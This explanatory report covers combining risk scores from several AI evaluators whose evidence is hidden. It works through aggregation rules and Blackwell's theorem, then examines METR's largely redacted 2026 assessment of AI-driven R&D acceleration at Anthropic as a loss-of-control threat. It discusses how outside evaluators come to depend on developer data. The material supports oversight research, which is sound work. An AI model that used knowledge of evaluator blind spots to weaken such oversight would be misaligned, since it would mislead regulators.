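# Combining risk scores from several AI evaluators when the regulator cannot see their evidence

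## Several risk scores for one AI system, and no view of the evidence

Forecast aggregation combines several probability estimates of one event into a single estimate. Statisticians have worked on it since at least the 1960s, often to forecast the weather, the economy and elections. Regulators of advanced AI now face a version of this problem. Several evaluators (people, organisations or AI systems that test an AI system and report on its risk) examine the same model, and each gives the regulator a risk score, a probability that the model is dangerous in some stated way. The regulator has to allow the model, restrict it or ask for more tests, and a single number helps with that decision. An aggregation rule is the formula that produces this number from the scores.

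A regulator who sees only the scores cannot tell whether two evaluators ran the same public tests or did entirely separate work. Evaluators withhold test questions that could leak into the training data of later models, and attack methods or weapons-related material that could help a malicious reader. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends this practice. Developers also withhold evidence to protect trade secrets. The AI company Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on the company by the outside evaluator METR, because that evidence could help rival developers.

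### Two scores of 30%

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model can perform a certain dangerous task. Before any testing, the probability is 10%, perhaps because one in ten comparable models could do it. This is the prior, and the probability after taking evidence into account is the posterior. Two evaluators test the model, and each reports a posterior of 30%. Both are calibrated, which means that of the models an evaluator scores at 30%, 30% can perform the task, and likewise for every other score. What probability should the regulator assign after seeing both scores?

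If both evaluators looked at the same evidence, the answer is 30%, because the second report repeats the first. If their evidence is conditionally independent, the answer is about 62%. Conditional independence means that, given the true state of the model, the errors in one evaluator's evidence are unrelated to the errors in the other's.

The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety. The prior of 10% is odds of 1/9, and a score of 30% is odds of 3/7. Each evaluator's evidence has therefore multiplied the odds by (3/7) ÷ (1/9) = 27/7, or about 3.9. Two separate bodies of evidence of that strength multiply the odds twice:

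1/9 × 27/7 × 27/7 = (3/7)² ÷ (1/9) = 81/49

Odds of 81/49 correspond to a probability of 81/130, or about 62%. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) gives the formula for any number of evaluators. Under conditional independence, the formula uses only the scores and the prior, so a regulator who knew the prior could combine the scores without seeing the evidence.

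Counting cases may make the jump from 30% to 62% less surprising. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 models are dangerous. A test flags 900 of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 2,100 of the 9,000 safe ones. Of the 3,000 flagged models, 900 are dangerous, which is the 30% that the evaluator reports. A second evaluator who reads the same test result flags the same 3,000 models, so the figure stays at 30%. If the second evaluator instead uses a different test, of equal quality and with unrelated errors, that test flags 90% of the 900 dangerous models, or 810, but only 490 of the 2,100 safe ones. Of the 1,300 models with two flags, 810 are dangerous, or 62%.

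Double counting means multiplying twice when the evidence is shared. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example with medical tests: if test B tends to give a false positive whenever test A does, a patient who treats the two as independent will update too far. A regulator who double counts two scores of 30% errs on the side of caution, but one who double counts two low scores underestimates the danger. When the test above raises no flag, the evaluator reports 1.4%, since 100 of the 7,000 unflagged models are dangerous. If two evaluators report 1.4% from the same test, the combined risk is still 1.4%. A regulator who multiplies the scores as if they came from separate tests gets 0.2%, which understates the danger more than sevenfold.

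The evaluators may also share only some of their evidence. Suppose that half the strength of each evaluator's evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from a shared test and half from separate work. The factor of 3.9 then applies one and a half times instead of twice, and the two scores of 30% combine to about 46%.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, describe a coin drawn from a basket that holds one fair coin and one with two heads. Two forecasters each see a flip land heads, and each puts the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. The best combined estimate is 2/3 if they watched the same flip and 4/5 if they watched different flips. The two reports are the same in both cases, so Satopää and colleagues conclude that an aggregator needs an assumption from outside the reports about how much the forecasters' evidence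 overlaps.

Even when both evaluators are calibrated and the prior is 10%, the right answer to "30% and 30%" can be anything from 0% to 100%. If the two tests from the count above never falsely flag the same safe model, a model with two flags is certainly dangerous. This is possible because each test flags only 2,100 of the 9,000 safe models. The answer can also be 0% with two weaker tests that each flag 450 dangerous models and 1,050 safe ones, so that each evaluator still reports 30%. If these tests flag different dangerous models but exactly the same safe ones, a model with two flags is certainly safe.

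### Two scores of 50% and a certain answer

An information structure fully describes such a situation. It consists of the prior, what each evaluator may observe, and how those observations relate to the truth and to one another. Overlap in the evaluators' evidence is one feature of it. Arieli and colleagues constructed an information structure in which all the information about the truth is in the evidence and none of it is in the scores.

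Each evaluator makes one of two findings, A or B, and all four combinations are equally likely. The model is safe when the findings match and dangerous when they differ. For example, there might be two attacks on the model. Only one is in circulation, and the developer has blocked only one. The first evaluator finds out which attack is in circulation, and the second finds out which one the developer has blocked.

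| Attack in circulation (first evaluator) | Attack blocked (second evaluator) | State of the model | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | safe | 50%, 50% |
| A | B | dangerous | 50%, 50% |
| B | A | dangerous | 50%, 50% |
| B | B | safe | 50%, 50% |

An evaluator who knows only that attack A is in circulation has learned nothing about the danger and correctly reports 50%. The other evaluator also correctly reports 50%, but anyone who saw both findings would know the answer for certain.

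The two evaluators share no evidence here, but their evidence is not conditionally independent. If the model is known to be safe, one evaluator's finding determines the other's. A regulator can rule out double counting by checking that two evaluators worked separately, on different materials, but that check does not justify multiplying the odds.

### How far short a rule can fall

Comparing rules for combining scores requires a measure of error, and this literature usually uses squared loss. A score of x has a loss of (1 − x)² if the model is dangerous and x² if it is safe. A score of 30% therefore has a loss of 0.49 if the model is dangerous and 0.09 if it is safe, while a score of 50% has a loss of 0.25 in either case.

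The standard of comparison is the full-evidence benchmark, the score that someone would give who knew the information structure and saw every evaluator's evidence. Call that score q. The expected losses of a rule's score x and of the benchmark are then:

Rule: q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q)

Benchmark: q(1 − q)

The expected loss of a score x exceeds that of the true probability q by (x − q)². This difference is never negative, so no score has a lower expected loss than q, which is why squared loss suits the purpose. A rule's shortfall, averaged over everything the evaluators might have observed, is the expected squared distance between its score and the benchmark.

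In the first example, when both evaluators report 30%, a regulator who settles on 30% although the evidence was separate incurs an extra squared loss of (0.62 − 0.30)², or about 0.10. Settling on 62% when the evidence was shared produces the same extra loss. A score halfway between the two reduces it to about 0.026 in either case. Squared loss treats overstatement and understatement alike, which a regulator may not want. A regulator who considers a missed danger worse than a delayed product can still use the combined probability, but should account for that preference in the decision that follows, for instance by restricting models at a lower threshold.

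Regret is a rule's average shortfall under the least favourable information structure that the regulator still considers possible. This worst-case measure suits a regulator with no record of how these evaluators have performed together on earlier models. Arieli and colleagues model the problem as a single encounter for that reason, and point out that even a regulator who will deal with the same experts many times has to handle a first encounter.

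If the regulator rules out no structure, the lowest regret a rule can guarantee is 1/4. In the example with the two attacks, a rule always receives the same input, 50% and 50%, so it always gives the same answer, c. The model is dangerous half the time, so the rule's expected loss is ½(1 − c)² + ½c², which equals ¼ + (c − ½)². This is at least 1/4, and the benchmark's loss is zero, so no rule can guarantee regret below 1/4. A rule that ignores the evaluators and always answers 50% achieves 1/4, because its loss never exceeds that in any structure.

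A regulator who knows the prior can guarantee a smaller error, but still no smaller than by ignoring the evaluators' scores. With a prior of 10%, always answering 10% gives an average squared error of 0.09, and no rule can guarantee less. Suppose two evaluators each independently draw a number from one to ten, and the model is dangerous exactly when the numbers match. Each evaluator always reports 10%, so the regulator learns nothing from the reports, even though the two numbers together determine whether the model is dangerous.

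The benchmark may seem unfair because it uses evidence that the scores do not convey. Satopää and colleagues distinguish it from a more modest one, the best forecast by someone who knows the information structure but sees only the reports. In the example with the two attacks, that person does no better than anyone else. But Arieli and colleagues changed the example slightly and obtained the same floor under the more modest benchmark. In their version, the evaluators report numbers just above and just below one half, such as 50.5% and 49.5%, and there are two possible structures. In one, equal scores mean danger and unequal scores mean safety; in the other, the meanings are reversed. Someone who knows which structure holds can always tell from the scores whether there is danger. A regulator who does not know can hardly do better than 50%, and the loss can be made arbitrarily close to 1/4.

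In this changed version, the regulator's difficulty comes from not knowing a single fact about how the two scores relate, not from the sealed evidence. The evaluators could supply that fact without revealing any test questions, which affects what a regulator should ask for.

Studying each evaluator separately would not supply the missing information. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, found that the floor remains exactly 1/4 for unrestricted structures even when the aggregator knows how often each expert gives each forecast. In the example with the two attacks, knowing that each evaluator always reports 50% would not help the regulator.

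Evaluators' scores may still be useful in practice, because the structures that force a regret of 1/4 are contrived and real findings seldom cancel so neatly. But the result does rule out a rule that works whatever the evidence looks like, so every useful rule rests on some assumption about how the evaluators' evidence is related. Arieli and colleagues showed that, for two experts, regret drops to a few hundredths under suitable restrictions.

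### The linear pool and the log-odds pool

Most rules in use belong to one of two families. One is the linear pool, a weighted average of the scores. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field's first fifty years, traces it back at least to Stone's work in 1961. The pooled score always lies between the lowest score and the highest, so two scores of 30% give 30% whatever the weights. That is correct when the evaluators share all their evidence, but no choice of weights can raise the result to 62%.

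The log-odds pool works on the logarithm of the odds, where multiplying odds becomes adding. In the form that includes the prior, one measures how far each score has moved from the prior on this scale, multiplies each movement by a weight, and adds the results to the prior's log-odds. For the two scores of 30% with a prior of 10%:

| Weight on each evaluator | Combined score | Evidence for which it is correct |
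|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 30% | the same evidence |
| 3/4 | 46% | half shared, half separate |
| 1 | 62% | conditionally independent |

The assumption about overlap is thus explicit in the weights, so a regulator can see it and dispute it. The prior drops out of the formula when the weights add up to one, but it must be included when they add up to more, and omitting it can cause large errors. Adding the log-odds of the two 30% scores with full weight and no prior gives 16%, which would be right only if the prior had been 50%. Forecasters often "extremize" an average, moving it towards whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer, to correct for the caution that averaging introduces. Extremizing the average of two 30% scores gives a result below 30%, even though both evaluators have found the model three times as likely to be dangerous as the prior implied.

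The two families also give different results when evaluators disagree. Scores of 1% and 50% average to about 26% in the linear pool and to 9% in an equally weighted log-odds pool. Scores near 0% or 100% strongly affect the log-odds pool. If one evaluator reports exactly 0%, the combined score is 0% whatever the others found, so a regulator who uses this pool should probably not accept a score of 0%.

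The simple average has a further defect, which does not depend on any fault in the evaluators. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts, apart from the trivial case where one forecast gets all the weight, is itself uncalibrated. The 10,000 models from the first example, with two tests whose errors are unrelated, show how large the gap can be:

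| Result of the two tests | Models | Dangerous among them | True share | Average of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the model | 1,300 | 810 | 62% | 30% |
| One flags it | 3,400 | 180 | 5% | 16% |
| Neither flags it | 5,300 | 10 | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Each evaluator is calibrated on its own. Of the models it scores at 30%, 30% are dangerous, and of those it scores at 1.4%, 1.4% are. But the average of the two evaluators' scores is wrong in every row. In the worst group the average is 30%, which is half the true risk, so a regulator who reads it as "three such models in ten are dangerous" will badly underestimate the risk from the models that matter most. In the middle row the average is above the prior of 10%, although the true risk is below it.

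Averaging can still be a smaller mistake than wrongly multiplying the odds. Over all 10,000 models, the mean shortfall of averaging from the benchmark is 0.017. If the two evaluators had instead shared one test and the regulator had multiplied their odds as though they had run separate tests, the mean shortfall would have been 0.031. These figures are specific to this example and would change with the quality of the tests, but they give a cautious regulator who suspects heavy overlap some reason to accept an uncalibrated average.

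Ranjan and Gneiting propose recalibrating the average by passing it through a curve that corrects its typical errors. The regulator has to fit that curve to past forecasts with known outcomes, and there will be few of these for a danger that has rarely or never occurred. The right curve also depends on how much evidence the evaluators share. If two evaluators share all their evidence, an average of 30% needs no correction, but if their evidence is conditionally independent, it needs raising to 62%. A curve fitted to one panel can therefore give the wrong correction for a panel whose members share more or less evidence.

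## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic, published with its key evidence redacted

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. On 5 November 2026 it published a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development (R&D). A large speed-up could be dangerous because capabilities might grow faster than the measures for controlling them. Readers have METR's conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them, much like a regulator who holds only scores. Neither organisation gave a probability. METR stated its main finding as a multiple of an earlier pace of progress, and Anthropic rates risks in words such as "low" and "very low".

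### What METR saw and what it estimated

Almost all of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, the company it was assessing, which gave it access from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's own list of what it received, which also includes scores for internal models and forecasts of a future model's metrics. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR took no payment.

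Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. How far the gains carry over to open-ended research is much less certain.

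Part of the estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR found that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

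| Figure | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 | Anthropic's pace of improvement on well-specified tasks in October 2026, against March 2024 to October 2025 | All of METR's evidence, including what Anthropic redacted |
| 1.9 | Growth of the benchmark index since October 2025, against the earlier rate | Anthropic's models |
| 1.4 | The same growth | Models from all developers |
| 12 | How much faster staff thought they did their own work | Informal polls on Anthropic's Slack |

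METR suggested that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. They also measure something different, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may fail.

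Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes a lasting change in its pace look more plausible. From the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made one jump and then returned to its old pace. But Anthropic progressed rather slowly just before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It called that judgement substantially uncertain.

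### What METR could publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the report, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and to state whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for reaching them.

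The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR stated that the table and the notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The published evidence includes the benchmark analysis, the staff polls and some remarks from interviews. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas. Mowshowitz points out that the withheld evidence includes the analysis of bottlenecks. The public can read that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but not how METR reached that view.

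A regulator can use a list of gaps to see where a conclusion rests on hidden evidence, but not to judge how strong that evidence is. METR also found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted removed. Even the complete text might not show how strong the evidence is, because much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.

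METR's earlier work involved far fewer important redactions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, no redacted information mattered to the conclusions except where METR noted it. However, a text without redactions can still rest on evidence that readers never see, and a regulator who checks only for redactions would miss this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026, lists no specific redactions for comment. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of the results.

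### The August risk report and its private version

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It kept its rating of the risk from automated R&D at "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before, because its models now did so well on its best task-based tests that the tests no longer showed how capable the models were.

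The private version, which METR read, was less definite about the factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

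Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, after reading her colleagues' November report, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis.

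| Text | What its writers had seen | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report, public version | Anthropic's internal data | Research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two |
| The same report, private version | The same data | Central estimate just below two, but more than two is plausible |
| METR's review, 5 November | The private version and extensive other internal data | Risk of catastrophe low, but the July models may have crossed the threshold |
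| Anthropic's filing, 10 November | Its own later data and METR's published work | Threshold met, because of expected progress |

The three parties' evidence is largely nested. The public saw the August report with its omissions, METR saw the private version and much else, and Anthropic had all of that plus whatever it chose not to share. A party counts as "better informed" in the formal sense only if it passes a stricter test, which the next section explains.

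In the simple examples with two scores of 30%, calibrated evaluators who had seen the same evidence gave the same score. Anthropic and METR drew on the same internal record but described it differently, because the record needed interpretation. METR's review gives a regulator a second reading of the same evidence. This can correct errors of judgement, which may be a reason to average the two readings. Multiplying the odds would wrongly treat METR's review as a separate set of facts.

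The two organisations also measured different things. Anthropic's August statement compares its research with the same research done without AI, while METR's November estimate compares the present pace with an earlier one. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without the extra help from AI the pace would be 1.2, so on this rough calculation AI has multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The true speed-up from AI is probably higher, since AI already gave some help before October 2025, but METR's "about two" does not by itself contradict Anthropic's "less than two". A regulator has to check that two scores refer to the same event before combining them.

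### How the evidence came to overlap

METR's evaluations of successive Anthropic models show how an outside evaluator can come to depend on the developer's evidence. In June, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 mainly with its own tests, including 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did so well that METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR wrote that a more confident assessment would take more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

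For the next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic and on what METR already knew about trends and earlier models. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also ran a small number of its own tests, for which Anthropic gave it access to the model over ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

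Anthropic included that summary in its *System Card* (2026), which it released with the model. In the same document, Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as low and said that METR's external testing had produced consistent findings. The agreement between the two organisations gives a regulator less additional evidence than it seems to, because much of what METR knew about the model came from Anthropic.

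A regulator who treated the two ratings as separate evidence would underestimate the danger, as with the two 1.4% scores from a single test. But METR also ran some tests of its own, so the agreement between the ratings still deserves some weight.

METR probably moved from its own tests to Anthropic's data because models are becoming too capable for outside tests to measure, which leaves the developer's internal records as the best evidence. Every evaluator wants those records, so evaluators' evidence may overlap most for the most capable models.

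A regulator could also count one model twice because it has several names. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. METR (2026) published a summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it prepared on 23 September using access to the model and some information from Anthropic. The version it tested appears in the November assessment as "Model 3 Early". METR notes this and refers readers to the November assessment for its broader view, but a regulator who missed the note might treat the two texts as separate findings about two models.

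The terms of METR's texts also vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. In a summary on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) warned that it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. A regulator who turned that summary into a score for "threshold crossed" would be scoring a question METR had not tried to answer.

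Less is public about other outside evaluators. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore wrote on 3 December that the government's AI Security Institute tests the world's most capable models before their release and has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic. He did not name the models or describe what the developers supply. METR lists the institute among its partners and provides technical assistance to the European AI Office. Partners may well share methods or data, but a partnership does not prove that they do. A regulator that received scores from METR and the institute could not tell from these statements how much the two scores rely on the same methods or data.

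### Producing facts and analysing evidence

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood, distinguishes several kinds of outside risk assessment. One of his distinctions is between producing facts, for example by testing a model, and analysing evidence, or working out what the known facts imply about risk. He thinks the two need different skills and finds it odd that people often conflate them. He also expects that in the most dangerous period outsiders will produce only a small share of the relevant facts and companies will report the rest.

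If he is right, evidence is not independent just because the analyst is. Two analysts with no ties to each other or to the developer could both depend on the same internal benchmark scores, and an error in those scores would mislead both. METR's November assessment was mostly analysis in this sense, while its June evaluation of Mythos 5 mostly produced facts.

Another of his distinctions concerns whose secrets a published conclusion hides. Shlegeris speaks of "evidence-laundering", by which he means no criticism, when a conclusion relies on facts that the report does not state. An evaluator who reports a plain fact that readers cannot check is not doing this. One who reports only that private facts make things look acceptable is. The hidden facts may be the company's or the evaluator's own, and Shlegeris classifies real projects accordingly:

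| Project | Kind of work | Hides the company's secrets | Hides the evaluator's secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests by METR and the AI Security Institute | Producing facts | No | Yes |
| Security break-in tests | Producing facts | Yes | No |
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report | Analysing evidence | Yes | No |
| AI Lab Watch, a public scorecard of AI companies | Analysing evidence | No | No |

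Who owns the secret evidence affects whom a regulator should ask for it. An evaluator can show a regulator its own secret test questions in confidence, but when the secrets belong to the company, as in METR's assessment, the evaluator may have no right to share them.

Shlegeris also asks how an evaluator should score a company that refuses access. A bad score gives companies a reason to grant access, but it is no longer the evaluator's best estimate. AI Lab Watch at first rated Google poorly on security because the company disclosed little, and some staff at Google DeepMind thought the rating less credible as a result. A regulator who combines scores needs to know whether a high risk score reflects evidence of danger or a penalty for secrecy, because the formulas for calibrated evaluators do not apply to penalties.

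### Conclusions without evidence, and Parliament's request

The main argument for publishing redacted conclusions is that the alternative may be no outside assessment at all. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) observes that AI companies have been the main source of details about the technology and its risks. METR's access let it compare the public and private versions of the August report, and it told the public about the difference. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a safety argument for the redactions, saying that the details could show other companies how to go faster, and faster progress is the danger that METR was studying. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

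The August report is probably the best evidence for the other side. "Not yet by a factor of two" was compatible with Anthropic's central estimate, but it gave readers little idea of how close that estimate was to two. Anthropic both chose the wording and held the figures. METR's involvement only partly solves this problem, since METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". An evaluator that depends on a company for access may also hesitate to offend it. One reader of Shlegeris's essay compared this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and, in the reader's account, stayed quiet because the client was too big to lose. Shlegeris agreed that the tension was concerning.

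On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic. He asked for the complete report or an explanation of each redaction by 4 December, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White declined to provide the complete report or the omitted information, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify.

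Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day with a narrower request, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He argued that a reason to keep material from the public does not justify withholding it from a committee that would not publish it. Anthropic's reply had not addressed that option. Sharing the material in confidence would address the worry about rivals if the committee's members can keep it confidential, though each further reader adds some risk of a leak. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published nine days before the first letter, had already listed the lack of statutory powers for access to models among the gaps in British regulation. In the United States, Mowshowitz has urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic, following a suggestion by the journalist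 Kelsey Piper.

### What the published texts let a regulator infer

A regulator who can read only the published texts still learns more than one who sees only the two scores. METR disclosed where most of its evidence came from, so the regulator can treat Anthropic's assessment and METR's as resting on largely the same facts, and avoid multiplying their odds as if they were independent. The regulator can also see that both rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low but differed over the threshold. The level of risk and the threshold are separate questions, so each needs its own combined score.

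Anthropic's broad agreement with METR makes it less likely that METR misread the data, since Anthropic could have pointed out errors, but it adds no new evidence about the pace of progress. The regulator should not treat the agreement as a reluctant admission, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and some investors may welcome rapid progress.

The strength of the hidden evidence is much harder to judge. METR's informal range of 1.3 to 3 is almost as wide as the range of 1.1 to 2.9 from the published benchmark analysis, but the two ranges cover different uncertainties. The benchmark range shows how one estimate changes under different assumptions, while METR's range reflects its judgement of everything it saw, including whether benchmarks measure the right thing. The hidden evidence could therefore have been strong and still have left METR's range wide. The regulator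 also cannot tell how much METR's estimate of "about two" depends on that evidence, or whether Anthropic's "low" and METR's "low" stand for the same probability.

The regulator would need to know which facts any further evaluator, such as the AI Security Institute, produced itself and which it received from Anthropic. Each evaluator could provide a list, modeled on METR's table of evidence, that gives the origin of each main piece of evidence and the other evaluators known to hold it, but not its contents. If even that list would reveal too much, the regulator could ask each evaluator to predict another's score, a method discussed in a later section.

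## Auditors with different access to a model: when one is better informed than another

Suppose two auditors examine the same AI model. One can only query it, while the other can also inspect its internals and read the developer's documents. A regulator who receives different scores from the two will be inclined to trust the auditor with more access. In the early 1950s, the American statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of evidence is better than another for every purpose. His standard is strict, and in many pairs of auditors, neither has better evidence than the other by that standard.

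### Blackwell's theorem

The theorem applies to any procedure whose result depends, partly by chance, on a state of the world that matters to someone's decision. Here the state is whether the model is dangerous, and the result is what an auditor reports. Three statements about auditors A and B are equivalent, so if one of them is true, all are:

1. For every decision that depends on the state, a regulator does at least as well with A's report as with B's, whatever the options are and whatever each mistake costs.
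2. B's report is a garbling of A's. Someone who had only A's report could add random noise to it and produce reports that are right and wrong exactly as often as B's.
3. When both auditors are calibrated, A's scores are more spread out around the same average, which is the prior. More exactly, each of B's scores is an average of some of A's.

A garbling cannot be more useful than the original, because a regulator who holds A's report can add the noise, obtain a report as good as B's, and do whatever a regulator with B's report would have done. The converse is harder to prove. It states that if A is at least as useful as B for every decision, then adding noise to A's reports is enough to turn them into B's. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this only for two states, such as "dangerous" and "safe", and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons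 of Experiments*, gave a proof that covers more states and procedures with infinitely many possible results.

If the three statements hold, A ranks above B in the Blackwell order. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) notes that the order is only partial, so it can leave two auditors unranked.

### Three auditors with known error rates

Suppose three auditors each flag or clear 10,000 models, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Auditor A flags 900 of the dangerous models and 1,800 of the safe ones, so a model that A flags is dangerous with probability 900/2,700, or 33%. The other scores are calculated the same way.

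| Auditor | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Score after a flag | Score after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 33% | 1.4% |
| B | 70% | 40% | 16% | 5.3% |
| C | 50% | 5% | 53% | 5.5% |

B is a garbling of A. To imitate B, take A's results, keep each flag with probability 0.743, and turn each clean result into a flag with probability 0.314. The imitation then flags the right share of each group:

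Dangerous models: 0.9 × 0.743 + 0.1 × 0.314 = 0.70

Safe models: 0.2 × 0.743 + 0.8 × 0.314 = 0.40

The statement about averages also holds. The imitation flags 4,300 models, of which A had flagged about 2,006 and cleared about 2,294. A's scores for these 4,300 models average 16.3%, the same as B's score after a flag.

No such recipe turns A's results into C's, or C's into A's. Imitating C would require flagging A's clean results with a probability of about −0.08, and imitating A would require keeping C's flags with a probability of about 1.68. Blackwell's 1951 paper gives a quicker check for auditors with only two possible results: one ranks above the other exactly when its two scores enclose the other's two. A's scores of 1.4% and 33% enclose B's 5.3% and 16%, so A ranks above B. C's scores are 5.5% and 53%, so neither A's pair nor C's encloses the other. A different prior would change all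 these scores but not the ranking.

Whether A or C is more useful depends on how large a loss each mistake causes. Suppose the regulator either restricts or allows each model, and restricting a safe model causes a loss of one unit. The table shows the total loss over the 10,000 models when the regulator makes the best use of each auditor's reports.

| Cost of allowing a dangerous model | No auditor | A | B | C |
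|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,450 |
| 10 | 9,000 | 2,800 | 6,600 | 5,450 |
| 20 | 9,000 | 3,800 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

If missing a danger is twice as bad as restricting a model needlessly, the regulator should restrict models whose risk exceeds one in three. Models that A flags only just reach that risk, so acting on A's flags gains nothing, whereas more than half of the models C flags are dangerous. If missing a danger is 20 times as bad, the regulator should restrict any model whose risk exceeds 4.8%. A model that C clears still has a 5.5% risk, so the regulator restricts every model whatever C reports, but a model that A clears is safe enough to allow. A becomes more useful than C when missing a danger is about 3.4 times as bad as a needless restriction.

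A regulator who picks the wrong one of A and C for the decision at hand can lose thousands of units, but an average measure of accuracy would not show this. The mean squared loss is 0.070 for A and 0.071 for C, so by that measure the two look nearly interchangeable.

C does not rank above B in the Blackwell order, although it looks clearly better and is never worse in the table. To rank above B, C would have to be at least as useful for every possible decision, but B's clean result is very slightly more reassuring (it leaves a 5.3% chance of danger, against 5.5% for C's). If a missed danger is 17.5 times as bad as a needless restriction, B reduces the regulator's losses by 150 units and C does not reduce them at all.

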